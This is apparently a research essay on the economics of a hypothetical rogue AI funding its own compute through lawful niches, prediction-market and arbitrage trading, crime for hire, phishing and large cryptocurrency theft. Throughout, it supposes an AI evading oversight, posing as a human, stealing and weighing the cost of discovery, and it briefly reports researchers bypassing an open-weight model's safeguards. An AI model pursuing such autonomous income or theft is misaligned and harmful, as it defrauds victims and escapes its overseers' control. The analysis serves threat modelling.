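Copies of one AI might cooperate better than models from rival companies. Hanson suggested that some families of uploads would decide centrally when to make copies, so that no copy could make more on its own and the family could control the price of its work. In other families, an informal understanding might be enough. The developer of a closed model already has similar control, because it decides how many copies run and what customers pay for them.

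A rogue AI would not be bound by that restraint, so it could profit from it. For example, suppose a family of copies does contract law. Each job takes $10 of compute, the family charges $30, and customers want a million jobs a year at any price up to $30. A rogue AI with the usual handicaps that takes 10,000 of those jobs would receive $27 and spend $12 on each. Its profit would be $150,000 a year, or 125 percent of its costs.

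The family could drive the rogue AI out by lowering the price to $13.33, but its own profit would fall from $19.8 million a year to about $3.3 million. If those were its only choices, the family would earn more by tolerating the rogue AI until it had taken five-sixths of the market. Reporting the rogue AI to the platform where it sells its work might cost the family less than a price cut. Cutting the price makes more sense if several rogue AIs are waiting to enter, or if the family can raise the price again soon afterward.

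The rogue AI's own growth is a larger threat to its profit. Hanson warned that if pirates stole even one copy of an upload, they might make millions of illicit copies. If a rogue contract lawyer multiplied like that, there would be more lawyers than work at $30, and the price would fall. At $13.33 a job, the rogue copies would only break even, while the lawful ones would still make $3.33. To keep its profit, the rogue AI would have to limit its own numbers too.

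## Niche markets and trading as sources of higher margins

If common work such as translation barely pays for the compute, a rogue AI can look for a service that few others offer. It could charge more for that service even when the average price of AI work is low, but it would have difficulty keeping other sellers from offering it too.

### How long an unusual service pays

Restaurants in a large city compete with one another, but no two are identical. Economists call this monopolistic competition: there are many sellers, and each has a slightly different product. A restaurant that raises its prices keeps the customers who like it best. The most profitable price is

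price = cost × ε / (ε − 1)

where cost is the expense of serving one more customer and ε, the elasticity of demand, is the percentage of sales lost when the price rises by 1 percent. At an ε of 1.5, the best price is three times the cost. At an ε of 10, when customers have close alternatives, it is only 11 percent above cost.

Suppose an AI turns engine manuals for old ships into searchable repair guides. Each guide costs $10 in compute and sells for $30, and it costs $2,000 a month to maintain the parts database and find customers. A lawful seller with 300 customers a month makes a profit of $4,000 a month. Other companies then copy the service. Once three sellers share the customers equally, each takes in $3,000 a month and spends $3,000, so none of them makes a profit even though the price is still three times the cost of the compute.

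A rogue AI with the same 10 percent identity discount and 20 percent hiding cost as before would receive $27 per guide and spend $12 on compute. It would make $2,500 a month as the only seller and lose $500 a month alongside two rivals. It would earn $15,000 before the rivals arrive if copying the service takes six months, but about $1,200 if copying takes two weeks.

Cheap legitimate AI labor shortens that period, because a competitor can have its own AI build the copy. The rogue AI could move on to another niche, but lawful companies would also keep searching for new niches until the expected profit only just covered the cost of the search. A rogue AI with higher costs would then lose money on an average search, so to make a profit it would have to be luckier or better at searching than the lawful companies.

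### Specialist skills

Specialist work pays well when few sellers can do it. A rogue copy of a widely sold model starts with the same skills as the lawful copies, but it could develop a specialty by collecting unusual data or building software that guides the model through a difficult job.

Forecasting gives a rough idea of how long such an advantage lasts. Several start-ups have built systems that help a general AI model research a question and estimate probabilities. *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, by the blogger Scott Alexander, cites a finding by the forecasting platform Metaculus that this extra engineering was equivalent to nine months of progress in general models. According to Alexander's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (2026), general models were only about six months behind the specialized systems by November.

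A more obscure specialty might go unnoticed for longer, but it would probably have few customers. Even as the only seller of repair guides, the rogue AI makes just enough each month to rent one H100 chip.

### Known names

Customers who cannot judge the quality of work often pay extra for a name they recognize. Alexander gives the example of Nate Silver, the American election forecaster. A company that hires an unknown forecaster of equal skill has to explain the choice to its investors, who have already heard of Silver. An AI with a similar reputation could also work for any number of customers at once.

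A rogue AI could build a reputation under a false name if its results were public. For example, *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) shows that an account named Hippopotamus_bartholomeus was in third place on August 20 in the summer 2026 Metaculus Cup, a forecasting contest open to people and AI. The account's score is the same evidence of forecasting skill whoever owns it. But few kinds of work are this easy to score, and a client who pays extra for a famous adviser usually wants somebody to hold responsible for bad advice.

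The premium may not be large either. Cui found a premium of 22 to 24 percent for good reviews. If sellers without reviews only break even, a rogue AI that earned this premium but had a 20 percent hiding cost would make a profit of about 2 or 3 percent.

Reputation does keep lawful AI out for a while, because a new company needs time to earn one. A rogue AI would also start with no reputation, and it would have to compete with companies that can advertise, sign contracts and name their staff. The better known it became, the more people would have a reason to find out who was behind it.

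### Work reserved for people

Lawful AI can't compete for some work, however cheap it gets, because the law may require a licensed person, such as a notary, or customers may want a human. Prices for this work can stay at the level people charge, so a rogue AI that passed for a person could earn far more than it spends on compute. For example, if human language tutors charge $40 an hour online and an hour of convincing conversation takes $2 of compute, the AI would keep most of the $40.

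Posing as a human seems to be the best opportunity for a rogue AI in otherwise lawful work, although posing as a human tutor, for example, may well be fraud ("Illicit work and theft" covers crime). It depends on customers being unable to tell that they are hiring an AI. Widespread AI would give customers more reason to check, and people who can prove they are human would benefit from the suspicion.

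For licensed work, a rogue AI could pay a real license holder to sign for it, but the license holder can demand most of the profit. Suppose a safety report costs $10 in compute and sells for $500 with an engineer's signature. If many AI sellers want that signature, they will bid up the engineer's fee until it is close to $490. Lawful sellers can also bid, and an engineer who works with them is less likely to lose the license.

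Legal barriers can also disappear quickly. If a government allowed AI to sign safety reports, lawful sellers could enter the market the same day. A preference for human tutors would probably fade more slowly.

### New products

A new product has no competitors at first, so its inventor can charge whatever customers will pay. A patent can extend that period, but applying for one makes the design public, and the patent holder has to sue anyone who copies it. A rogue AI could hardly go to court, so a patent would show competitors how to copy its product without stopping them.

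The AI could try to sell the idea to a company instead. The company would want to see the idea before paying, and might then not need to pay. A lawful inventor can ask for a confidentiality agreement, but the rogue AI could not enforce one.

A method is easier to keep secret when customers see only its results. An AI with a new method for designing batteries could sell battery designs without explaining the method. Competitors could still study the designs, and their own AIs might find the method independently. A product that customers can inspect, such as a phone app, would be much easier to copy. Even before anyone copies it, an app has to compete with other apps that do nearly the same thing.

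An AI that could repeatedly invent things beyond the ability of any lawful AI would earn a great deal, but it would have more than ordinary ability. A single such invention is more plausible, and its value would depend on the lead times discussed in "How much could be earned before prices fall, and afterwards".

The barriers that last longest, such as licenses, patents and famous names, therefore mostly protect sellers who can identify themselves. A rogue AI can anonymously sell an unpatented product or a specialty that requires no license, but so can anyone else. Trading is more promising for a rogue AI because a trader has no customers to reassure.

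### Why accurate forecasts may not pay

A trader earns money by knowing something before the price reflects it. In a prediction market, a contract pays $1 if a stated event happens. If the contract costs p dollars and the true probability of the event is q, a buyer's expected profit per contract is

profit = q − p

An AI that correctly gives an event a 70 percent chance expects to make 10 cents when it pays 60 cents for a contract that pays $1 if the event happens. If other traders have equally good AIs, they buy too, and the price rises to 70 cents. The first AI's forecast is still as accurate, but the AI can no longer make money from it.

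AI systems now forecast about as well as the best people. They took the top two places in the summer Metaculus Cup, which no AI had won before (AFP, *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future*, 2026). In July, Metaculus forecasters had put the chance of a bot winning at 15 percent. In a separate comparison, ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question, a gap that chance could easily explain (Wilson, *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, 2026). The gap had been 20 points in the second quarter of 2025. Four of the professionals still beat every individual bot.

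Beating human forecasters is easier than beating a market price, which already combines the views of many traders. ForecastBench, a test that compares AI with skilled human forecasters, shows participants the current market price for some of its questions. The Forecasting Research Institute, which runs the test, announced in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* that AI had probably caught up with the best people. But Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, compared 527 sets of forecasts with the prices participants saw and found that 442 were significantly less accurate than the price. None was demonstrably more accurate after a correction for the number of comparisons.

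ForecastBench's own baseline models scored 51.5 on these questions without the price, where answering 50 percent every time scores 50. With the price, they scored 68.1, but repeating it would have scored about 71. Harford (2026) similarly reports in *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?* that AI systems did no better or worse than the market on interest-rate decisions.

Prices are also reliable on average. Alex Tabarrok's *Prediction Markets Are Accurate* (2026) describes a study of about a million questions in which events with a forecast probability of p percent happened about p percent of the time. That doesn't rule out profits. If it rains on 30 percent of days and the market price implies a 30 percent chance of rain every day, the forecasts are right on average, but a trader with a weather radar could still make a lot of money.

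### Trading with real money

In early 2026, *Prediction Arena* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gave six leading AI models $10,000 each to trade on Kalshi, a prediction market. The models could search the web and keep notes, and they made decisions every 15 to 45 minutes. After 57 days, they had lost between 16 and 31 percent. The same models lost an average of 1.1 percent over a shorter period on Polymarket, a prediction market that uses cryptocurrency. They could search the whole market on Polymarket, but had to choose from 29 series of questions on Kalshi.

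These models included GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, which newer models have overtaken, and they had little specialized software. A better system can do very well. Alexander spoke to a trader whose AI had turned $35 into $2 million on Kalshi in seven months, doubling its money about every two weeks. The trader said he couldn't do it again, because the AI had already taken the easy money and people with similar AIs were starting to compete for what was left.

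This is one trader's account, and people who lost their $35 are less likely to be interviewed. But it is the clearest example here of an AI that started with almost nothing and made a substantial amount. $2 million would rent about 97 H100s for a year at $2.35 an hour each.

More typical returns are much lower. *Diversity, Efficiency, and Incentives in Political Prediction Markets* (2026) grouped traders in Kalshi's election markets by how often they traded. Those with more than 5,000 trades made up 0.2 percent of users and 78.7 percent of dollar volume. After fees, they earned $1.50 per $100 traded. People who made a single trade lost $55.90 per $100. The frequent traders may look more skilled than they are, because people who lose money early tend to stop before reaching 5,000 trades.

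### What arbitrage traders kept

Arbitrage means profiting from inconsistent prices. If exactly one of three candidates will win an election, and contracts on them cost 30, 40 and 28 cents, a trader can buy all three for 98 cents and be certain of receiving $1 for the winning one. Software can find such errors quickly, and when it trades on a blockchain, a public ledger of transactions, researchers can measure its earnings.

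Gebele, Mutzel and Matthes (2026), in *Executable Arbitrage and Market Efficiency in Prediction Markets*, estimated that traders made $1.12 million this way on Polymarket. Nearly all of it came from a conversion tool that lets traders exchange certain combinations of contracts for cash and other contracts without waiting for the result. The median profit per conversion was about $1 until July 2024, then fell to 20 cents through 2025 and 8 cents by early 2026. Gebele and colleagues think growing competition is a likely reason, but changes in the markets could also have contributed.

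The total depends heavily on what counts as arbitrage. *Unravelling the Probabilistic Forest* (2025), which used a looser definition, put the profit from inconsistent prices across linked outcomes at $29 million for the year to April 2025. The stricter method of Gebele and colleagues gives about $291,000 for the same period. The first study also found that a single account had made $2.0 million.

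Arbitrage between cryptocurrency exchanges is a larger business. Some exchanges run on a blockchain and update their prices only when a new block of transactions appears, which on Ethereum happens every 12 seconds. When the price moves on an ordinary exchange, traders race to buy or sell at the old price on the blockchain. They pay the builder, the company that assembles the next block, to put their trade first.

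Wu, Sui and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring CEX-DEX Extracted Value and Searcher Profitability*, estimated what 19 such traders earned between August 2023 and March 2025. The table shows the totals and the figures for three of the traders, one of them under a name the researchers invented.

| Trader | Volume | Trading gain | Paid to builders | Kept | Kept per $1,000 traded |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
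| Wintermute | $74.8 billion | $71.4 million | 66% | $24.3 million | $0.32 |
| SCP | $63.5 billion | $71.1 million | 81% | $13.7 million | $0.22 |
| "Lucian" | $3.9 billion | $10.9 million | 36% | $7.0 million | $1.79 |
| All 19 | $241.7 billion | $233.8 million | 61% | $90 million | $0.37 |

Traders paid builders about 61 percent of their gains to compete for a place in the block. That overstates what Wintermute and SCP lost, because they are part of the same businesses as the builders they mainly use. The other 17 traders paid builders about 43 percent of theirs. The figures for what traders kept are upper limits, since they leave out some trading costs and presumably the costs of staff and computers.

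Lucian's results support the case for niches. Wu and colleagues found that smaller traders like Lucian concentrated on less popular tokens, where price errors were larger. Half of their trades gained more than 0.4 percent, while the leaders usually made less than 0.2 percent. They had to keep their trades small, typically under $5,000, because larger orders would have moved the price against them. Even so, $7.0 million over 19 months would rent about 215 H100s for the whole period at $2.35 an hour each.

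Such niches became harder to keep. Wu and colleagues identified 23 main traders. By early 2025, 11 were still active, and three of those had 90 percent of the volume.

### When many traders have similar AI

A trader who is the only one to notice a $100 opportunity can keep most of it, but if two traders notice it, each will pay nearly $100 to go first. *Searcher Competition in Block Building* (2024) models this for n traders, each of whom finds any given opportunity with probability p. When p is greater than log(n)/n, which is about 4.6 percent for 100 traders, the validator, who approves the next block, almost always ends up with the entire gain.

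If each of 100 traders has a 1 percent chance of finding a given opportunity, a trader who finds it has a 37 percent chance of being the only one. If each trader's chance of finding it rises to 5 percent, the chance of being the only one falls to 0.6 percent. This assumes that traders search independently. Traders who use the same AI model would tend to find the same opportunities, so they would compete even more often.

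Bids on the Polygon blockchain suggest that traders respond to this pressure. *The Bidding Games* (2025) followed one professional trader and found that its newer accounts bid a larger share of the gain. More complicated opportunities attracted fewer bidders. They were also bigger, so winners could keep more in dollars despite paying out a higher percentage.

Some traders have advantages that better AI would not remove. *Towards Decentralized Searcher Competition in MEV Markets* (2026) lists private information and close ties to block builders among them. On BNB Smart Chain, only approved builders may assemble blocks. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) report in *MEV in Binance Builder* that the two largest produced over 87 percent of the blocks and captured about 90 percent of the arbitrage profits. A rogue AI could trade on such a blockchain with only a wallet, but most of the profit would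 go to the approved builders.

Competition would still leave some pricing errors, because research costs money. FutureSearch, one of the forecasting start-ups, charges about $5 per question. At that price, a trader has no reason to investigate an error worth $3. If forecasts become ten times cheaper, it will pay to correct any error worth more than 50 cents. The remaining profit would fall with the cost of compute, much as it does for translation.

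Casual traders would still lose money to somebody. Alexander expects bots to end up competing with one another for sports fans' money. A rogue AI could win a share of it, but so could lawful trading companies, which have more capital and faster connections.

A lasting advantage would require much better forecasts than other AIs can make, and it is unclear how much better forecasts can get. Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, whom Alexander quotes, think trained people are already close to the limit for events such as elections. If so, no good AI will forecast much better than another. Alexander thinks AI may well go far beyond human forecasters, though he has found no decisive argument against their view. The room for improvement probably varies by subject. *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?* compares forecasts using the Brier score, an average of squared errors. Prediction markets improve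 on a coin flip by only 0.04 points in sports, while professional forecasters improve on it by 0.13 points on Metaculus questions, which are mostly about geopolitics.

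## Illicit work and theft

Companies that sell AI labor train their models to refuse criminal work. Making lawful work such as translation cheaper does not directly lower what criminals charge one another or what they can steal. A rogue AI could therefore earn money by doing what its lawful competitors refuse to do, which is the strongest reply to the cheap-labor argument.

In crime, the identity discount and the hiding cost would not put a rogue AI at a disadvantage, because its human rivals also have to hide. If a criminal job sold for what it costs to do in hiding, the AI would break even, whereas it would lose 25 percent on a lawful translation. To grow, it would need criminal prices to stay above its own costs.

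### Pay for risk

Illegal goods often sell for far more than they cost to produce. The price of cocaine or heroin in the country that grows it is only 1 to 2 percent of the retail price in a rich country. The drug policy researchers Peter Reuter and Mark Kleiman offered an explanation in their 1986 essay *Risks and Prices*, which Caulkins and Reuter (2010), in *How Drug Enforcement Affects Drug Prices*, restate and revise. Dealers pass on the cost of seized drugs to their customers, and they also expect pay for the danger of prison and of violence from other criminals, much as deep-sea divers earn more than builders. In its simplest form,

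price = ordinary costs + q × L

where q is the chance that the police catch the seller on a given job and L is the sum of money that would make up for the punishment. Suppose an illegal job takes $12 of compute, including the extra cost of hiding. If q is 1 in 1,000 and a person would want $100,000 to accept the punishment, the person needs another $100 per job, and the price is $112.

This risk premium is hard to predict. Caulkins and Reuter think a cocaine seller in the United States was more than five times as likely to go to prison in 2005 as in 1985, yet the price of cocaine fell by three quarters. Pollack and Reuter (2014), in *Does tougher enforcement make drugs more expensive?*, concluded that prohibition itself raises prices far above those of a legal market, but found little evidence that tougher enforcement raises them further. Aziani (2026) writes in *On Reuter’s Contribution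 to Drug Policy Debate* that Reuter also warned against general claims about hidden markets. Evidence about cocaine is therefore a weak guide to the price of online crime.

The premium per job also depends on how many jobs the risk is spread over. Caulkins and Reuter use this to explain why most drug earnings go to street dealers as a group, who spread their risk over far fewer grams than smugglers do. Someone who wants $50,000 a year for risking prison has to add $50 to the price of each job if they do 1,000 jobs, but only 50 cents if they do 100,000. If AI tools let one criminal do a hundred times as many jobs without raising the chance of arrest, nearly all of the premium per job disappears.

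### What a rogue AI has to lose

An AI cannot go to prison. If the authorities found it, they might seize the compute it had paid for and the cryptocurrency in one wallet, while copies elsewhere kept running. Suppose that loss comes to $5,000. At the same 1-in-1,000 chance of being caught, the risk costs the AI $5 per job, which brings its total cost to $17. If people still set the price at $112, the AI keeps $95 per job.

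That profit lasts only as long as the other sellers are afraid of prison. Some hackers already have little to fear, because they work for a government or live in a country that will not extradite them. If enough sellers had costs of $17, competition would bring the price down to that.

A rogue AI could also have more to lose than a person does, because the discovery of one copy might start a search for all the others. If the AI valued its future at $10 million and a single discovery would end that future, a 1-in-1,000 chance of discovery on each job would mean an expected loss of $10,000 per job, and it would do better to avoid crime that pays $112. It might also need human accomplices, who would want the usual pay for risking prison.

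### How open entry drives earnings down

Crime that pays well attracts more criminals. In *A Profitless Endeavor* (2008), Cormac Herley and Dinei Florêncio of Microsoft Research applied this idea to phishing, in which a thief tricks people into giving away their passwords. They compared it to fishing in waters that nobody owns. Each boat catches as much as it can, so the boats together take too many fish and the catch shrinks.

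In their model, X is the pool of money that phishers could steal. Left alone, the pool grows by f(X) per week, quickly at first and then more slowly as it approaches its limit. Phishers steal H per week, and each stolen dollar removes m dollars from the pool. The value of m is at least 1, and it may be higher because victims become more careful with the money they have left. The pool stays the same size when

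f(X) = m × H

More phishing means a smaller pool. If phishers put in E hours of work in total, newcomers keep arriving until

H / E = a

where a is the cost of an hour's phishing, including what the phisher could have earned in another job. At that point, the average phisher does no better than in ordinary work.

For example, suppose phishers each steal $100 an hour when there are very few of them, and every additional 1,000 hours of phishing per week lowers each phisher's takings by $1 an hour.

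| Who can phish | Cost per hour | Hours per week | Takings per hour | Total stolen per week | Total profit per week |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One gang that keeps everyone else out | $20 | 40,000 | $60 | $2.4 million | $1.6 million |
| Anyone | $20 | 80,000 | $20 | $1.6 million | $0 |
| Anyone, with cheaper tools | $5 | 95,000 | $5 | $475,000 | $0 |

The first phishers to get the cheaper tools make a profit of $15 an hour, because they still take in $20 an hour. Then other people get the tools, phishing increases, and the profit disappears. The total amount stolen also falls, so Herley and Florêncio regard a surge in phishing as a sign of failure.

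In this model, cheap legitimate AI labor could lower criminal earnings even though lawful AI commits no crimes. If it reduced phishers' pay in other jobs enough to cut the cost of an hour of phishing from $20 to $10, they would together phish for 90,000 hours a week and take in only $10 an hour.

Making a crime easier can also increase the total stolen. If a crime needs so much skill that an hour costs $80, criminals in the example put in only 20,000 hours a week and steal $1.6 million. Tools that lower the cost to $50 raise the hours to 50,000 and the total to $2.5 million. In both cases, the average criminal earns nothing beyond these costs. AI could increase theft through difficult hacking in this way long before it makes such hacking as crowded as phishing.

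Herley and Florêncio considered whether phishing was too new for earnings to have settled. They point to the English privateers who robbed Spanish and French ships from 1625, whose unusually high profits disappeared within four years. The Klondike gold rush ended even faster. News of it reached Seattle in July 1897, more than 100,000 people set out over the next six months, and little gold remained by the summer of 1899. Newcomers may even push average earnings below cost, since people who hope to get rich often keep going while they lose money.

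The evidence on actual earnings is limited. Herley and Florêncio estimated that 0.37 percent of 165 million US web users typed a password into a phishing site each year, and that half of them had an account broken into and lost $200 each. That comes to about $61 million a year. Another study had counted 113,000 participants in one underground market, who would have received about $540 each if they had shared that money equally.

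Herley and Florêncio say the $61 million could easily be wrong by a factor of two or more, and nobody knows how many of the 113,000 were phishers. A survey by the research company Gartner implied losses about 50 times as high, or about $27,000 for each of the 113,000. Herley and Florêncio had good reasons to distrust that survey, including that a few very large reported losses pulled up the average. The theory that newcomers reduce profits is more convincing than any of these figures.

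### Rivals with open-weight models

A rogue AI that turned to crime would compete with criminals who use AI. They do not need a lawful company's permission, because they can remove the safeguards from an open-weight model and run it privately.

Open-weight models are now good at hacking. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic researchers used simple techniques to get past the safeguards of GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, in 64 to 100 percent of attempts. The same techniques did not work on Anthropic's own safeguarded models. Anthropic competes with Z.ai, but a US government center also rated GLM-5.3 as the most capable open-weight model for cyberattacks. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Barry, Epoch AI, October 2026) finds that GLM-5.3's cyber ability matches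 that of the best closed models six to seven months earlier.

Criminals have started to use such tools. In November 2026, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. It blamed freely available hacking software combined with cheap open models or illegally resold access to closed ones (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks*). The attacks exploited only familiar weaknesses, and good security practice would have prevented nearly all of them. The rise fits the early stage of Herley and Florêncio's model, in which cheaper tools bring in more attackers, but it does not show whether those attackers are making money.

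Hacking attempts by AI cost little to run. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models on a simulated company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours to break into. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* gives the cost of one long attempt as about $85 with Anthropic's Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. The cheaper models achieved less. GLM-5.2 got stuck about a third of the way through, and DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse. The simulated network also had no staff trying to stop the attack, so attacking a real network would probably cost more.

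Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports a higher cost for attacks on real software, with GLM-5.3 producing working attacks on six releases of the Firefox browser for roughly $1,000 each. Neither AISI nor Epoch AI estimated what a criminal could earn from such attacks. Comparing these costs with the $540 that Herley and Florêncio's figures imply for the average phisher would be misleading, because phishing in 2008 was a different and much simpler crime.

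The cheap-labor argument is about legitimate AI labor, so it does not cover crime, but open-weight models partly extend it to illicit work. If criminals can use these models as cheap labor, the effect on prices would be much the same. A rogue AI cannot charge $112 for a job that any criminal can get done with $12 of compute, unless the customer's alternative is a person who wants a lot of money for the risk.

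The rogue AI would still gain something if its human rivals wanted pay for their time and risk. In the phishing example, a person with an open-weight model might spend $5 an hour on compute and want another $10 for themselves. People would then stop joining in once takings fell to $15 an hour. The rogue AI would need only $5 to cover its compute, so it would make a profit of $10 an hour. If it phished for 1,000 hours a week, it would make about $10,000, enough to keep roughly 25 H100 chips running all week at $2.35 an hour each.

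The rogue AI could also expand until it had driven everyone else out. To keep takings just below $15 an hour, it would have to phish for about 85,000 hours a week, and it would make a profit of about $850,000 a week. Competition from a second rogue AI with the same costs would remove most of this profit. An operation of that size would attract much more attention, and the example leaves out what the AI would lose if it were caught.

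Safeguards on AI models prevent crime, but they also protect a rogue AI from competition by human criminals who would use the same models. Herley and Florêncio made a similar observation about phishing in 2008. If the only aim were to reduce the amount stolen, they wrote, one might encourage as many people as possible to phish. They rejected the idea because phishing does more harm by destroying trust in email and online business than by taking money. Releasing more hacking models without safeguards would be an equally bad way to limit a rogue AI's income.

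### Selling services to other criminals

A rogue AI could sell its skills to criminals instead of stealing anything itself. Herley and Florêncio suggest that experienced phishers may sell their services because newcomers overestimate what they will earn. Suppose a newcomer expects to steal $1,000 with a service that will bring in only $200. The seller can charge $500 and make more than it would by using the service itself.

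But other sellers can exploit the same newcomers, and competition would push the $500 down toward the cost of providing the service. Many customers could also run an open-weight model themselves, just as people now use a chatbot instead of hiring a translator.

Customers have good reason to distrust the sellers too. In *Nobody Sells Gold for the Price of Silver*, Herley and Florêncio note that stolen account details sell in bulk for a small fraction of the money in the accounts, and they doubt that large sums change hands in such markets. A thief who could easily empty an account holding $1,000 would not sell the password for $10, so either the account is hard to empty or the seller is lying.

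A rogue AI that delivered what it sold would still earn less because other criminals cheat their customers. If half of all sellers take the money and deliver nothing, a customer will pay at most $50 in advance for a service worth $100. The AI might build a reputation under a false name and charge more. It would be at less of a disadvantage than on a freelance platform, because its rivals also use false names. But a well-known criminal attracts police as well as customers, and an AI that sells to strangers may sell to an undercover officer.

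Crime for hire therefore looks like a modest source of income unless the rogue AI can do something that open-weight models cannot. A rogue copy of a leading closed model would start with such an advantage. "How much could be earned before prices fall, and afterwards" covers how much a lead of several months is worth.

### Theft

A thief has no customers, so no competitor can undercut the thief's price. The expected profit from an attempt is

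profit = p × k × V − C

where V is what the victim has, p is the chance of success, k is the share that the thief manages to keep and spend, and C is the cost of the attempt. Cheaper AI lowers C without lowering V. Competition reduces the profit only if other thieves reach the victims first or their attacks lead victims to improve their defenses.

If an attempt costs $1,000 and the thief can keep half of the stolen money, a victim with $10,000 is worth attacking only if at least 20 percent of attempts succeed. For a victim with $1 million, 0.2 percent is enough. The richest victims are therefore attractive even if they are very hard to rob, although a serious attempt on one would cost far more than $1,000.

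A single theft can bring in billions of dollars. Hackers took $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance in October 2026, according to Euronews' *FBI blames North Korea for $6.3 billion Binance crypto hack* (2026). The money was gone within minutes, and the theft was the biggest in cryptocurrency history, according to ABC News' *FBI blames North Korea for stolen billions from Binance in biggest hack* (2026). At $2.35 an hour per chip, $6.3 billion would rent about 306,000 H100 chips for a year. It is also about a hundred times Herley and Florêncio's estimate of what phishers stole in the United States in a year.

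Few thieves succeed on the scale of the Binance theft, which the FBI linked to a North Korean hacking campaign called TraderTraitor. Radcliffe's *FBI Says North Korea Behind $6 Billion Binance Crypto Theft* quotes a financial crime specialist as saying that the group had robbed other platforms, but never on this scale. If 113,000 thieves tried and only one succeeded, stealing $6.3 billion, the average would be about $56,000 each, but the typical thief would get nothing.

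Average earnings are therefore a poor measure of the danger. In Herley and Florêncio's model, the average criminal's earnings are limited, but a rogue AI that succeeds once may have all the money it needs. If 1,000 copies each made one independent attempt with a 1-in-1,000 chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeded would be about 63 percent. The other copies could lose everything they spent without reducing the total gain by much.

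Theft is a serious weakness in the cheap-labor argument, because a surplus of lawful translators doesn't affect how much cryptocurrency an exchange holds. The Binance theft shows that a single theft can bring in far more than a rogue AI of ordinary ability could expect from lawful work. It isn't evidence that an AI could do the same on its own, since the FBI attributes the theft to state hackers.

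Stolen money can also be hard to keep. The FBI published a list of the thieves' cryptocurrency addresses within days and asked exchanges and other companies to block transactions with them. According to Radcliffe, the thieves had begun converting what they stole into Ethereum, and investigators expected them to move it through services that make it harder to trace. A rogue AI would have to do the same and then spend the money at companies that rent out compute. Even if it kept only 1 percent of $6.3 billion, it would have $63 million, enough to rent about 3,060 H100 chips for a year.

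North Korea can also survive being blamed, because it has territory, an army and its own computers. A rogue AI that runs on rented chips has none of these, and several government agencies would pursue it after a theft this large. Many smaller thefts would attract less attention, but the AI would then compete with ordinary criminals for the same poorly defended victims.

### AI-assisted defense

Lawful AI can reduce what a rogue AI steals by making potential victims harder to rob. Defenders can hire lawful AI to search their software for flaws, so this work gets cheaper for them even though it doesn't for criminals. In the theft formula, better defense lowers p, raises C, or both.

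Fasano and colleagues report that trusted defenders with early access to Anthropic's model Claude Mythos Preview found more than 10,000 flaws in important software before criminals had a comparable model. *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) reports that large technology companies now fix hundreds of flaws in a single update, and that developers of the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system, fixed more than a thousand in one month.

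One fix can protect millions of computers, and the sooner victims install it, the less an attack earns. Suppose an attack costs $1,000 to develop and brings in $500 a day until victims install the fix. The attacker makes a $6,000 profit if they take two weeks and breaks even if they take two days. But GLM-5.3 produced its Firefox attacks before users had received the fixes, so defenders may have to deliver updates much faster than they do now.

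For now, attackers may benefit more from AI than defenders do. According to *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026), David Chismon, a senior official at the NCSC, argues that defenders cannot yet use AI as freely as attackers can. An attacker loses little if its AI fails many times, but an AI that a company allows to change its systems may shut down the business by mistake. In September, software makers were already issuing fixes at a record rate, but observers had not seen a comparable rise in attacks. Two months later, the NCSC reported the marked rise. In December, it warned in *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* that progress in frontier models had changed the risks for every organization.

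The security expert Bruce Schneier argues that restrictions on commercial models might keep dangerous knowledge from attackers for a few months at best, because they do not apply to open models that people run themselves. He adds in *Cybersecurity and the Gap Between Skill and Ability* that an AI cannot learn to find and repair flaws without also learning how to exploit them. He still expects an enormous benefit to security.

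Better defenses would not cut a rogue AI's profit by the same proportion as the amount stolen. In the phishing example, the AI that had driven out its human rivals made $850,000 a week. If better defenses halved the takings at every level of effort, it would need only 70,000 hours a week to keep those rivals away, and it would still make $700,000. If defenses cut the takings by 90 percent, people would give up phishing, because even the first hour would bring in only $10, less than the $15 they want. The rogue AI could continue, but it would make at most $62,500 a week.

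Better defenses will also spread unevenly. Binance covered its losses with company funds, according to The New Indian Express' *FBI accuses North Korea of stealing over $6 billion* (2026), and a company that can lose $6.3 billion has a strong reason to spend heavily on security. A small business with $10,000 in the bank may not install updates on time even when they are free. If AI protected 99 percent of a million such businesses, the remaining 10,000 would still hold a total of $100 million, though a rogue AI would have to compete for it with thieves using open-weight models.

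## How much could be earned before prices fall, and afterwards

The cheap-labor argument applies to a market where prices have already fallen. But there is an earlier period when AI can do a kind of work and customers still pay what a person would charge. A rogue AI that sold its labor during this period could save the profit and use it to cover its costs later. The argument therefore holds only if the period is short or the rogue AI's sales are small.

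### An example with 100 copies

Suppose a rogue AI runs 100 copies of itself, and each copy finds 500 hours of paid work a month, about two thirds of the time available. Customers pay $50 an hour, and the work takes $5 of compute an hour at the normal rental price. With the same 10 percent identity discount and 20 percent hiding cost as before, the rogue AI receives $45 an hour and spends $6. It keeps $39 an hour, or $1.95 million a month over 50,000 hours of work.

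Now let the price fall steadily from $50 to $5 over a year. After t months, the profit per hour is

profit = 0.9 × (50 − 3.75t) − 6

The profit per hour sold starts at $39 and reaches zero after about 11.6 months, when the price is $6.67. The total is about $11.3 million. By the end of the year the AI loses $1.50 on every hour it sells, so it would do better to stop selling.

The total is proportional to the length of the period, and it roughly doubles if the price stays at $50 until the end and then drops all at once.

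| Length of the early period | Total profit if the price falls steadily | Total profit if the price holds, then drops |
|---|---|---|
| 4 months | $3.8 million | $7.8 million |
| 10 months | $9.4 million | $19.5 million |
| 12 months | $11.3 million | $23.4 million |
| 24 months | $22.5 million | $46.8 million |

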